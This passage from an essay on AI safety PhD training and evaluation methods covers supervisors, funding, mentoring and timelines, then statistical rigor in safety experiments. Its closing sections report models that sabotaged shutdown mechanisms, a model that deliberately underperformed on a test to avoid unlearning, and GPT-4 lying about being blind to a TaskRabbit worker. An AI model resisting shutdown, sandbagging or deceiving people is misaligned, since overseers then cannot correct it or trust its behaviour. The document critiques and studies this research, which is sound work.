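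The degree is narrower than its name suggests. York specializes in safety assurance, meaning collecting evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and keeping that evidence up to date. The proposal's main example is a cancer screening service that has to adapt to different regions and new medical knowledge without endangering patients or treating some groups worse than others. Students can also work on safe retraining, human oversight and explaining what an AI system does.

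Some of this overlaps with alignment. The center's suggested reading includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, both of which Steinhardt helped to write. But when UKRI announced the money, Ibrahim Habli, the center's director, said that safety methods already existed, so Britain didn't need to start from scratch. Many alignment researchers would disagree, at least about systems much more capable than today's. A screening service can be tested on the kinds of patients it will serve, but the same approach may fail for a system that recognizes the test and behaves well only until it is over.

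A student who wants to study that problem might fit it under human oversight at York, and would get good training in how to argue from evidence that a system is safe. They would still need someone on the supervision team who knows the alignment literature. York has made it much easier to find a supervisor for AI safety in the broad sense, but has probably done less for students who want one for alignment.

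Programs with similar names can differ a lot in subject. An older British center, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, offers a four-year PhD program run by King's College London and Imperial College London. According to the center's *Training the next generation of experts*, the program emphasizes symbolic AI, in which people write a system's knowledge and rules in an explicit language. Researchers can prove things about such a system that they can't prove about a large neural network. A graduate would know a lot about verification but might need to learn different experimental methods before working on language models.

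### CHAI and the newer groups

CHAI, with about 25 PhD students, remained the largest academic group devoted to the problem in the stricter sense. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with more than $11 million, about twice the grant that launched the center. Five of CHAI's eight founding professors are on at least one of the two lists of supervisors.

CHAI's former students may matter more to the supply of supervisors than its founders do. Two of them, Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac, are on both lists. Students funded by other programs have also become supervisors. The 80,000 Hours table lists Ruth Fong, one of the first Open Phil AI Fellows, at Princeton, and both lists include Zhijing Jin, a 2022 Buterin fellow who is now an assistant professor at Toronto. At least four of the 103 supervisors were therefore at CHAI or held one of these two fellowships as students.

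Training supervisors this way is slow. Hadfield-Menell, already a student when CHAI opened, finished his thesis in 2021. A student who joined him at MIT that autumn and took the median time for an American doctorate would finish in 2027 and could start supervising students a year or more later. Money that Open Philanthropy gave to Berkeley in 2016 could still be leading to new professors in the 2030s.

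Newer groups, such as Krueger's and Steinhardt's, usually consist of one professor and their students, so each depends heavily on that professor's plans. When a professor moves to another country, as Krueger did, students have to move too, find a new advisor or continue at a distance. If a professor left CHAI, their students could still have colleagues there who understood their topics.

Universities also have centers that cover a wider range of subjects. *Our People*, a page from Stanford University's AI safety center, lists graduate students working on subjects including robot learning, AI's effect on misinformation, formal verification and alignment. *AI Safety PhD Positions and Research Visits*, from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, advertises places in Tübingen, Germany, for work on safety, alignment and secure autonomous agents. Such advertisements were rare in Europe in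 2018.

### Money, language models and opinion

Professors had several reasons to become more willing, and it is difficult to separate them because they arrived at about the same time.

Funding is the easiest to document. The safety grants of 2015 were small. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later led a coalition of governments, research organizations and philanthropists that offered up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Four Canadian researchers received funding through it, including Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, both fellows at the Alberta institute Amii, which announced the awards in February (Amii 2026). Neither Kong nor Jiang is on the lists of supervisors, so applicants who rely on those lists may miss many professors with alignment grants.

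Private money is still more important in America. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, and that Coefficient Giving has granted over $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024. That total includes grants to nonprofits and individuals as well as universities. Transformer discloses that it is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

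Language models gave professors AI safety questions they could study. A professor of natural language processing had no obvious way to contribute to the mathematical models that CHAI built in its early years. Once capable language models were available to download, the same professor could investigate whether a model gives false answers that it internally represents as false, and a student could run the first experiments within weeks on a few chips. The 80,000 Hours table reflects this change, with interpretability, truthfulness and human feedback accounting for 31 of its 58 names.

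Student interest also drew professors into the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisors had pushed some language researchers toward mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they explained in a partly joking passage. Professors who change direction because of demand from students and funders may change again if that demand falls.

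Changes in academics' opinions are harder to measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organization Apollo Research, talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics during his master's degree and PhD in Tübingen, in settings ranging from long conversations to exchanges in front of a poster. Most were more open to the subject than he had expected. They liked technical problems, such as how to see what a neural network is doing, but disliked being told that AI might kill everyone.

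Hobbhahn thought these conversations had become much easier over about three years. He suggested that models had become good enough for people to imagine the danger, and that researchers were explaining it better. He also pointed out that he had become more practiced and more senior, which would have made the conversations easier even if nobody's opinion had changed.

His account is weakest on professors, who matter most here. He talked to only a handful of them, since nearly all his conversations were with students and early-career researchers. The professors tended to dismiss the problem more quickly than the students did, though some were intrigued. He also noticed that people who agreed with him rarely acted on it. Many academics preferred to describe their existing research as safety research instead of changing it, because they needed publications and saw a new subject as a risk. In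 a later update he found people much more receptive, but guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did. If professors behave the same way, some of the growth in the lists comes from faculty relabeling work they were already doing.

Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They disagreed about whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this would be dangerous.

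Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 was probably lower, and would be 13% if nobody else was interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Language models and larger grants later provided roughly those things.

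Five or six months later, about half of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are surprisingly large effects for one conversation. But very few of the people Gates wrote to replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample toward friendly people. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have made it less likely to attract people already worried about the subject. The researchers may also have exaggerated the effect to please an interviewer they liked.

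Both accounts mostly describe opinion before ChatGPT made language models famous in late 2022, and neither is a survey of professors. The best evidence for the later change is what academics told Transformer. Krueger said that until quite recently most of his colleagues had considered alignment "very fringe". Saphra remembered the field having a reputation something like that of a religion looking for recruits, but now called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Two professors' impressions are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the growth of the lists and the size of the grants.

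### Places for students

A longer list of supervisors doesn't necessarily mean more places for students, because some of the professors best known for alignment have gone to companies. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Bowman as the head of Anthropic's work on evaluating alignment, and includes a publication led by Dragan in its section on Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's list still included both in November 2026, Bowman as an assistant professor at New York University and Dragan as an associate professor at Berkeley. Professors can keep a university post while on leave or working part-time elsewhere, and may continue to advise their current students. An applicant can't tell from the list whether they take new students.

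The two professors who left are a third of the six in the strict count above. CHAI's new students in 2020 came to study with only two professors, one of whom was Dragan.

Pay is one reason professors leave for companies, and it affects students too. Transformer estimates that the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Professors can still teach after moving to a company. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentor fellows for a few months at a time, so some of the time they spent on doctoral students now goes to fellows. A professor who leaves may mentor more people than before, but each for less time.

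The cost of computing limits what the remaining professors can offer. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, who now runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that academic computer science isn't structured to support that. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, and that some think their work is less relevant without access to them.

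This affects some projects much more than others. A student needs a company's help to study how its training methods change the behavior of its largest model, but can look for signs of deception in a downloaded model or pay to test a commercial one without that help. Access varies even inside companies, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics. A professor with a modest grant can therefore still supervise good experiments, but may have trouble persuading an ambitious applicant of this.

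Demand has also grown, perhaps faster than the number of supervisors. Saphra said academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, which are easier to count than PhD applications on one topic, rose almost fivefold between the summer cohorts of 2023 and 2026, while the Future of Life Institute's list less than doubled between April 2024 and November 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and many MATS applicants wouldn't want a doctorate. Transformer reports that MATS applications rose about twentyfold in three years, which is hard to reconcile with the program's own figures.

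If 60 of the 103 listed supervisors each took one new student a year, and half of those students worked on safety, there would be 30 new doctoral students in safety a year, plus 12 at York. Both assumptions are invented, and the true number could easily be twice as high, particularly if the lists omit many suitable professors. By comparison, MATS made 126 offers for a single cohort in 2026. There are probably many more doctoral places than in 2019, but they are still scarce compared with the number of people who want to enter the field.

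For applicants in late 2026, the difficulty may have shifted back toward funding. AISI has closed applications to the Alignment Project and thought a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The Future of Life Institute has paused the Buterin fellowship, so a professor who joined its list to get a funded student may now have to find the stipend elsewhere. York planned to open the competition for its 2027 places in November or December.

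## The argument that more safety researchers should take a PhD

In March 2024, Adam Gleave argued that more people going into AI safety should take a PhD. He thought that too many people who hoped to lead research were working alone or taking engineering jobs instead. His essay with Ortega and McGowan rests on four premises:

1. The field is short of research leads.
2. People learn to judge research ideas mainly through frequent feedback from more experienced researchers.
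3. A good PhD provides this feedback for years.
4. Independent research and jobs as a research contributor usually don't.

Gleave recommends the PhD for future research leads but not for most other roles, and he doesn't think it teaches students to judge whether their work matters for safety. His premises are also qualified by "good" and "usually", so his argument could hold for most applicants but not for a particular one.

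The 80,000 Hours career guide, which Gleave reviewed, calls the PhD practically the default for anyone who wants to be a research lead, though it adds that contributors can become leads without one. Most leads have a PhD, but this is weaker evidence for doing one than it seems, because many of them trained when there were few other routes, and PhD programs admit people who already show promise in research.

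### Demand for research leads

For MATS's 2024 interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into "connectors", who develop new ways of thinking about a problem, "iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from each one, and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Most organizations wanted to hire iterators, and one interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Safety teams at the AI companies had a backlog of experiments, and most small organizations already had a founder whose idea everyone else was pursuing.

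This only partly contradicts Gleave. An experienced iterator with good taste can lead a team, and the report's main example of an iterator is Ethan Perez, Tomasz Korbak's external mentor. But someone who finished a PhD with an original agenda and was slow at running experiments might have struggled to find a job outside a university.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organizations still preferred iterators, but the report described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experimental work, and expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. If they are right, the case for training research leads is stronger than when Gleave wrote. However,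 the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and a student who starts a PhD in 2027 will probably graduate after the period these forecasts cover.

### What a failed project teaches

Suppose a student thinks a language model's internal activity shows when it is lying. Working alone, they spend six months collecting true and false statements and training a detector, then discover that it responds to unusual wording, which happened to be more common in the false statements. They have learned one lesson in that time, and may not know whether the idea was bad or they tested it badly. A mentor who had seen similar detectors fail could have asked about the wording in the first meeting. The student could have changed the design that afternoon and brought another idea the following week.

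With 45 working weeks in a year, a mentor who judges one idea a week gives about 22 verdicts in the time the project takes to give one. The mentor will sometimes be wrong, though, and information theory offers a rough way to compare a few reliable verdicts with many unreliable ones. If good and bad ideas are equally common, a yes-or-no verdict that is right with probability p carries this much information, in bits:

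information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A perfect verdict carries one bit and a coin toss none. The probabilities below are invented.

| Source of feedback | Chance of being right | Verdicts in six months | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished project | 90% | 1 | 0.53 bits |
| Very good mentor | 70% | 22 | 2.6 bits |
| Fair mentor | 60% | 22 | 0.64 bits |
| Poor mentor | 53% | 22 | 0.06 bits |

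The very good mentor gives the student about five times as much information as the finished project. The fair mentor gives only slightly more than the project, and the poor one gives almost none. Gleave's second premise therefore depends on how accurate experienced researchers are. The *TASTE* study measured agreement between researchers rather than accuracy, but it found agreement close to chance, which is a reason not to assume that a mentor is right 70% of the time.

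The calculation also treats the mentor's mistakes as independent. A mentor who wrongly dismisses a whole line of research will make the same mistake every week, and the student will learn it. But a mentor usually explains the verdict, and the explanation may help the student judge many later ideas. Finishing projects also teaches experimental skills that students don't learn from having ideas rejected in a meeting.

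### Hours with a mentor

An hour a week with a mentor adds up to 12 hours in a 12-week program and 225 hours in a five-year PhD with 45 working weeks a year. If the doctoral student meets the mentor only once every two weeks, the minimum Gleave suggests, the total is still about 112 hours, about nine times as many as in the 12-week program.

About half of the more than 3,700 doctoral students in a 2025 global survey said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them, according to an editorial in Nature (2025). The figure was 61% in Britain and 60% in Germany. Among those studying in the United States, it was 48% (273 of 568), according to Nature Portfolio (2025). The students came from all subjects, and the survey can't show how many got less than Gleave's minimum, because half an hour a week would meet it but counts as less than an hour.

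Supervision also varies widely from student to student. For *Supervision during PhD*, the Belgian research funder F.R.S.-FNRS asked 836 people with doctorates how often they had discussed their project with their supervisor. 178 said several times a week, and 156 said only once a month. Hour-long monthly meetings would add up to 60 hours over five years.

Comparing 12 hours with 225 is also unfair to short programs, because someone who finishes one still has 213 of the 225 weeks left. If they spend those weeks in a job where they discuss research with an experienced manager for an hour a week, they will have had as much mentoring as the doctoral student. If they work alone on grants, they may stay close to 12 hours. The comparison therefore supports Gleave's case against independent research much better than his case against contributor jobs. To argue against those jobs, he has to show that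 managers mostly discuss how to carry out a project and seldom which project to choose. That is plausible at a large company, but it depends on the manager.

An independent researcher who commented on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) said they had avoided a PhD largely because of the pay. They found it hard to learn rigor and publish papers without the contact with academics that doctoral students have. They still thought skipping the PhD was worth it, because they could spend their time learning just the skills they needed for alignment.

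Comparing hours also leaves out what the mentor knows. Twelve hours with a safety researcher may teach a student more about which questions matter than 225 hours with a nominal advisor. But a supervisor who watched a student's first project fail can notice when the third is going wrong for the same reason, and a 12-week program is too short for a mentor to do this.

### Poor methods and weak incentives

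Some critics of Gleave's essay object that many PhDs teach poor methods or reward dishonest work. A student whose supervisor reports only the best runs will probably learn to do the same, and if conferences accept the papers, neither has much reason to stop. In Nature's survey, 41% of students named pressure to publish as a key concern. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide by a doctoral student, warns readers not to be "co-opted by standard academic incentives", since the most important work may not produce more papers. The guide says it is fine for students to sometimes work on what other researchers care about to get a hearing later, as long as they don't deceive themselves about its importance.

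Defenders of the PhD can reply that Gleave recommends a good PhD, and that people outside universities face similar pressures when they apply for renewals and extensions. A doctoral student with a careless supervisor may at least meet a stricter committee member or reviewer who asks for baselines and runs with several random seeds, both of which Gleave also mentions. These points defend the PhD as a form of training, but applicants still have to find a careful supervisor.

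Supervisors may also have little reason to teach. Nature agrees with Gleave that they have an incentive to supervise well, pointing out that good supervisors tend to run more productive groups and attract stronger students. But the editorial also urges universities to train supervisors and reward good supervision, which would hardly be necessary if existing incentives were strong. The doctoral student's guide says there is very little deliberate instruction on how to do a PhD, and that much of what exists is banal or bureaucratic.

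80,000 Hours goes further and describes a PhD as working alone for long periods with very little supervision or feedback, which is nearly the opposite of Gleave's third premise. The Belgian figures suggest that each description fits some students.

### Students' health

A doctorate can also harm students' mental health, though probably less often than surveys suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky et al., 2021) combined 16 studies of 23,469 PhD students and estimated that 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 31%) had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Most of the studies couldn't show whether the PhD was responsible, since people who are already unwell might be more likely to start one.

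*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish medical records to compare students who started a PhD between 2009 and 2011 with people who finished a master's degree in the same years and didn't go on to a PhD. In a given year, 6.7% of the doctoral students had a diagnosis of depression or medication for it, compared with 5.6% of the others. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the whole difference appeared during the PhD. If the PhD caused the difference, there is about one extra case a year for every 90 students.

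Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, found a larger change in prescriptions for all psychiatric medication. By the fifth year, students' use was 40% higher than before the PhD, and it fell notably after that, when most of them graduated. The effect may look bigger partly because this figure compares students with their own past rather than with other people of the same age.

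Sweden may also be a better place than America to be a doctoral student. Swedish universities employ their doctoral students, who get parental leave and have the right to change supervisor after a conflict. In Nature's global survey, about 43% of students had experienced discrimination or harassment, most commonly bullying or general mistreatment. In around four in ten of the bullying cases, the student named their supervisor as the bully.

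None of this evidence directly compares a PhD with the other ways into AI safety. Someone working alone on six-month grants may be under more strain than a student with five years of funding. The health evidence is a good reason to avoid a bad supervisor and to leave a PhD that is going badly, but a weaker reason to prefer independent research.

### Whether mentors are scarce

Some readers thought mentors were easier to find outside universities than Gleave suggested. MATS's surplus of willing mentors in winter 2024–25 supports their view. But the hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed a year later described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Organizations with money to hire were turning away promising candidates because nobody had time to train them.

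These findings are compatible because a researcher may happily mentor a MATS fellow for ten weeks but hesitate to take responsibility for a junior employee for years. Newcomers can therefore find a mentor for a few months fairly easily if they get into a program, but have more trouble finding one for the years that Gleave thinks a research lead needs. Some interviewees also said that three-month projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

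Professors routinely make the longer commitment, which supports Gleave's argument. But according to the same interviews, safety employers put little weight on generic academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and a lot of weight on an evaluation from a known safety researcher.

### Whether five years is too long

The objection that has gained most force since 2024 is that AI may change too quickly for a long degree to be worthwhile. In early 2023, Lawsen, then an advisor at 80,000 Hours, tried to estimate how much of a career's value a delay would lose. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would arrive after January 2029, about six years later. They gave a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. If work done after AGI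 is worth nothing, a six-year delay leaves 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value. A delay that made someone slightly more than twice as effective would be worthwhile.

Strictly, this holds only if AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If it is most likely to arrive soon after the student graduates, they will have fewer useful years left and the delay will do more harm. Lawsen didn't trust the forecasts to this precision, and thought the fit between the person and the particular PhD mattered much more.

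A defender of the PhD can make the point with simpler numbers. Someone with ten useful years ahead who spends five on a doctorate halves their working time. But if the training makes their research three times as good, they produce 15 units of value instead of 10. In general, the PhD comes out ahead if

q × (T − D) > T, or T > qD / (q − 1)

where q is how many times better the research becomes, T is the number of years before the person's work stops mattering, and D is the length of the degree. For a five-year PhD:

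| Gain in quality (q) | Useful years needed to break even (T) |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.5 |
| 2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 15 |
| 1.25 times | 25 |

With only seven useful years left, even the threefold gain isn't enough, because the graduate produces 6 units and someone who skips the PhD produces 7. The threefold gain is also an assumption, and probably a generous one, because people who skip the PhD improve too. If the same person would become twice as good after five years at a company, a PhD that makes them three times as good breaks even at 10 years instead of 7.5. If they would become 2.5 times as good, it breaks even at 15 years.

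Work done sooner may also be worth more. A commenter on Lawsen's post argued that the field was growing so fast that doing a year of field-building work one year earlier could make it 10% to 20% more valuable. The commenter also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than 10 people working for ten. If value falls by a factor of 1.15 with each year of delay, the second half of a ten-year career is worth about a third of the total. A PhD that took up the first half and tripled the person's output in the second would therefore leave the total value of their work almost unchanged.

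Lawsen replied that other factors favor waiting. Researchers will know more about what advanced AI looks like shortly before it arrives, and experienced leads become more valuable as the field grows and takes in more junior people. A PhD also replaces someone's least experienced years at work, when they would have been learning the basics anyway, and students do useful research before they graduate. Lawsen cited Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD. If research during the PhD is worth half as much as the work it replaces, the threefold gain breaks even at 6.25 years instead of 7.5.

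By 2026 some career advice had become more urgent. Qureshi summarizes an interview with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had talked to researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Todd says people should take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within a few years. He plans for scenarios in which AI takes anywhere from a couple of years to a few decades to outperform people at most tasks, and he explains how to move into work on AI risk within months.

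An applicant who can't choose between such scenarios can average over them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2, 10 and 25 useful years are equally likely. Without a PhD, the applicant produces 12.3 units on average. If a PhD triples the quality of their later work, but their work during it counts for nothing, they produce 25, because the gain in the longest scenario outweighs the loss in the shortest. If it improves quality by a factor of only 1.5, they produce 12.5, and the choice is almost even. For this applicant, finding out whether a particular supervisor would teach them much more than the best available job is probably more useful than refining a forecast of AI progress.

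Students can also change their mind, since leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. Being able to leave protects them if warning signs appear a year or two before AI makes their work obsolete. As Lawsen noted, it doesn't help if they learn that time is short only when AGI arrives.

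## Baselines, repeated runs and error bars in safety experiments

Arguing for the PhD in the comments on his 2024 essay, Gleave said that work by people with neither a PhD nor close mentoring often lacks baselines, multiple random seeds and confidence intervals. This is easier to check than most claims about training, because readers can see whether a paper reports several runs. The claim doesn't cover people who had a strict mentor but no PhD, such as some MATS fellows.

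### What each omission allows

A baseline is the simple method or untreated condition against which researchers compare a result. Suppose a detector trained on a model's internal activity correctly labels 85% of the model's statements as true or false. That accuracy alone doesn't show how the model represents truth, because if 85% of the statements are true, labeling every statement "true" would be just as accurate. Asking the model whether it was lying might be more accurate.

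If a model deletes a file in 30% of the runs in which an operator threatens to replace the model, the threat may still not be the cause. To find out, the researcher has to run the same scenario without the threat. In experiments on behavior, researchers usually call this untreated condition a control.

A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of an experiment, and repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how much the results vary by luck. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of nine models on three sets of math problems, with 20 seeds for each model. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their typical variation, ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One set had only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raised the score by more than 3 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5, two equally good models tested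 once each would differ by more than 10 points about one time in six. A researcher who tried five seeds and reported only the best would gain almost 6 points on average without improving the model.

Those seeds affected only finished models' answers. Training the model again from a different seed can also change the result, as Jan Leike pointed out in 2018. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) is a tutorial on how many training runs researchers need to compare two learning algorithms reliably.

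A confidence interval shows how large an effect the data would still allow. Its absence is especially misleading when a model appears perfectly safe. The usual formula for the interval around a proportion p, measured in n runs, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model misbehaves in 0 of 20 runs, the estimated rate is zero and the confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) has no width, which wrongly implies that 20 runs are enough to rule out misbehavior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small samples. One of them, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of 0 to 16% here, so the data are consistent with a model that misbehaves in one run in seven.

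Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual formula for error bars on simulated results for which they knew the true value. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained that value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Many tests of advanced abilities have fewer than 100 questions, because experts have to write each one.

### A difference of six points

Suppose model A misbehaves in 12 of 100 scenarios and model B in 6 of another 100. A company might be tempted to announce that B is twice as safe. The 95% interval for the difference is

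0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 100) ≈ 0.06 ± 0.079

or about −2 to 14 percentage points. B might be much safer than A, or slightly less safe.

This assumes 100 unrelated scenarios for each model. Many researchers write a few scenarios and then vary the details, such as the name of the company or the date. If a model misbehaves in one variant, it will probably misbehave in the others too, so each extra variant adds less information than a new scenario would. With m variants of each scenario and a correlation of ρ between variants, the effective number of scenarios is

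n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten variants of each of ten scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. The interval now runs from about −12 to 24 points. Writing more variants would hardly help, because with ten original scenarios and this correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 20.

| Scenarios per model | Effective number | 95% interval for the difference |
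|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 10 variants each | 18 | −12 to 24 points |
| 50 scenarios, 2 variants each | 67 | −4 to 16 points |
| 100 different scenarios | 100 | −2 to 14 points |
| 400 different scenarios | 400 | 2 to 10 points |

The table assumes the rates stay at 12% and 6%. Four hundred different scenarios would be enough to show that B misbehaves less often, but writing them could take months.

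Testing both models on the same scenarios is cheaper. Some scenarios tempt almost any model, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. Suppose both models misbehave in five of the 100 scenarios, only A misbehaves in another seven, and only B in one. The totals are still 12 and 6, but the models now differ in only eight scenarios, and the interval becomes

0.06 ± 1.96 × √((0.08 − 0.06²) / 100) ≈ 0.06 ± 0.054

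or about 0.6 to 11.4 points. Pairing would not have helped if the two models had misbehaved in entirely different scenarios.

This interval excludes zero, which would normally make the difference statistically significant, but it is based on only eight scenarios, seven of which went against A. Eight tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Bowyer and colleagues also found, in simulated paired comparisons, that the standard intervals were too narrow when samples were small. A careful researcher would call the result suggestive and write more scenarios.

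### The critique of research on scheming

Much of this came up in a dispute over experiments on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people it serves while appearing to cooperate. In July 2025 Summerfield and colleagues at AISI published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares this research with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes their main charges, which are that many of the experiments relied on anecdotes, lacked "hypotheses and control conditions", and had little theory behind them, and that researchers often exaggerated what the results meant.

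The document OpenAI published with GPT-4 includes a famous story in which the model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse the web. The model still produced the lie, but the story can't show how often a model would do this unprompted, or whether it would have lied if the researcher had suggested something else.

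The best defense of anecdotes is that one example proves something can happen. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, also at AISI, accept this in *Propensity Inference* (2026) when the aim is to show that a model's safeguards can fail. A company that wants to know whether its model can ever be prompted to attempt blackmail needs only one transcript of it doing so. The defense doesn't cover claims about how common a behavior is or why the model does it.

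Some of the criticized experiments came from organizations founded or run by people with doctorates, which complicates Gleave's argument. The Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, ran the TaskRabbit test for GPT-4, and its founder, Paul Christiano, has a PhD from Berkeley. Marius Hobbhahn also did a PhD and runs Apollo Research, which is known for its experiments on scheming. The critique describes problems with a young field in which researchers with and without doctorates work on the same teams.

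### Why models resisted shutdown

The nonprofit Palisade Research ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind. It gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish. Palisade tried different instructions, and *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer ones reduced the sabotage, but that OpenAI's models often still resisted.

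Rohin Shah suggested trying to find out why, and Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the attempt. The researchers built a similar environment and used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as noncompliance. When they warned Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance that it must allow the shutdown, it complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

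The team suspected that the prompt didn't make clear which instruction mattered more, the math or the shutdown. They rewrote it to put the shutdown first, and compliance rose to 100%. It stayed there when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have provoked resistance if the model was trying to preserve itself. Compliance was also 100% in a control where the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 runs under each of these conditions.

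A model that never resists in 1,000 runs could still resist in up to about 0.3% of runs, and the researchers said that a larger sample might contain some resistance. They concluded that the experiment was too sensitive to its wording to be good evidence of a desire for self-preservation, but they didn't claim to have ruled one out.

The controls didn't end the argument. One commenter replied that a model can recognize that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. If so, the new prompt outweighed the reasoning that worries safety researchers without removing it, and nobody can write such an instruction for every harmful thing a model might find useful. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the model might resist only because shutdown would stop its assigned task, which is different from a general tendency to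 preserve itself. The commenter rejected the distinction because many tasks would give a model the same reason to resist.

They both accepted the result but disagreed about what to infer from it. A confidence interval would not help resolve that disagreement, but better experiments could, for example by giving models ways to avoid shutdown that are less obvious and not mentioned in the prompt.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the published version of Palisade's study, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, with a 95% interval of 96% to 98%. The interval is narrow because Schlatter and colleagues repeated the same setup many times. It accounts for chance variation within that setup, but not for how much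 the rate would change with different wording, which they found could matter a great deal. Models were even less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers normally use for standing rules.

### A sandbagging experiment with the ambiguity removed

Two MATS fellows, Gerson and Aditya, found a similar problem in their version of an earlier Apollo experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test (*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, 2026). A model about to take an arithmetic test reads in a document that any model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will undergo "unlearning". DeepSeek R1 could get nearly every question right but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like a model protecting itself.

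Gerson and Aditya read the model's reasoning and saw that it kept quoting one sentence from the prompt, which said the testers wanted to determine whether it could be deployed. The model apparently took this to mean that they wanted it to score low so that it would qualify for deployment. The fellows removed the sentence, made the document longer, and moved the passage about consequences into a list of past changes at the bottom. Sandbagging fell to 4.2%, close to the model's failure rate when it had good reason to do well. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero.

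Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the behavior. They are probably right, but they changed several things at once. A threat may also have less effect on a model when it appears near the end of a longer document, especially if it is next to a note saying the developers had removed it so that models wouldn't see it. Changing only the sentence about deployment would have been a cleaner test.

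The fellows had close mentoring from Neel Nanda and another experienced researcher, so their work doesn't contradict Gleave, but it does suggest that people can learn to look for missing controls in a program lasting months. The fellows drew five rules from building more than 20 environments. The behavior should have several plausible causes and should not be expected from the model's training. The user's wishes should be clear, nothing in the setup should hint at the bad behavior, and the scenario should be realistic.

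*Model Incrimination* (2026), a conference paper on the same problem, describes six environments in which researchers can practice telling malign motives from confusion. Under its method, researchers list possible explanations before testing any of them.

### Twelve factors and 628,653 samples

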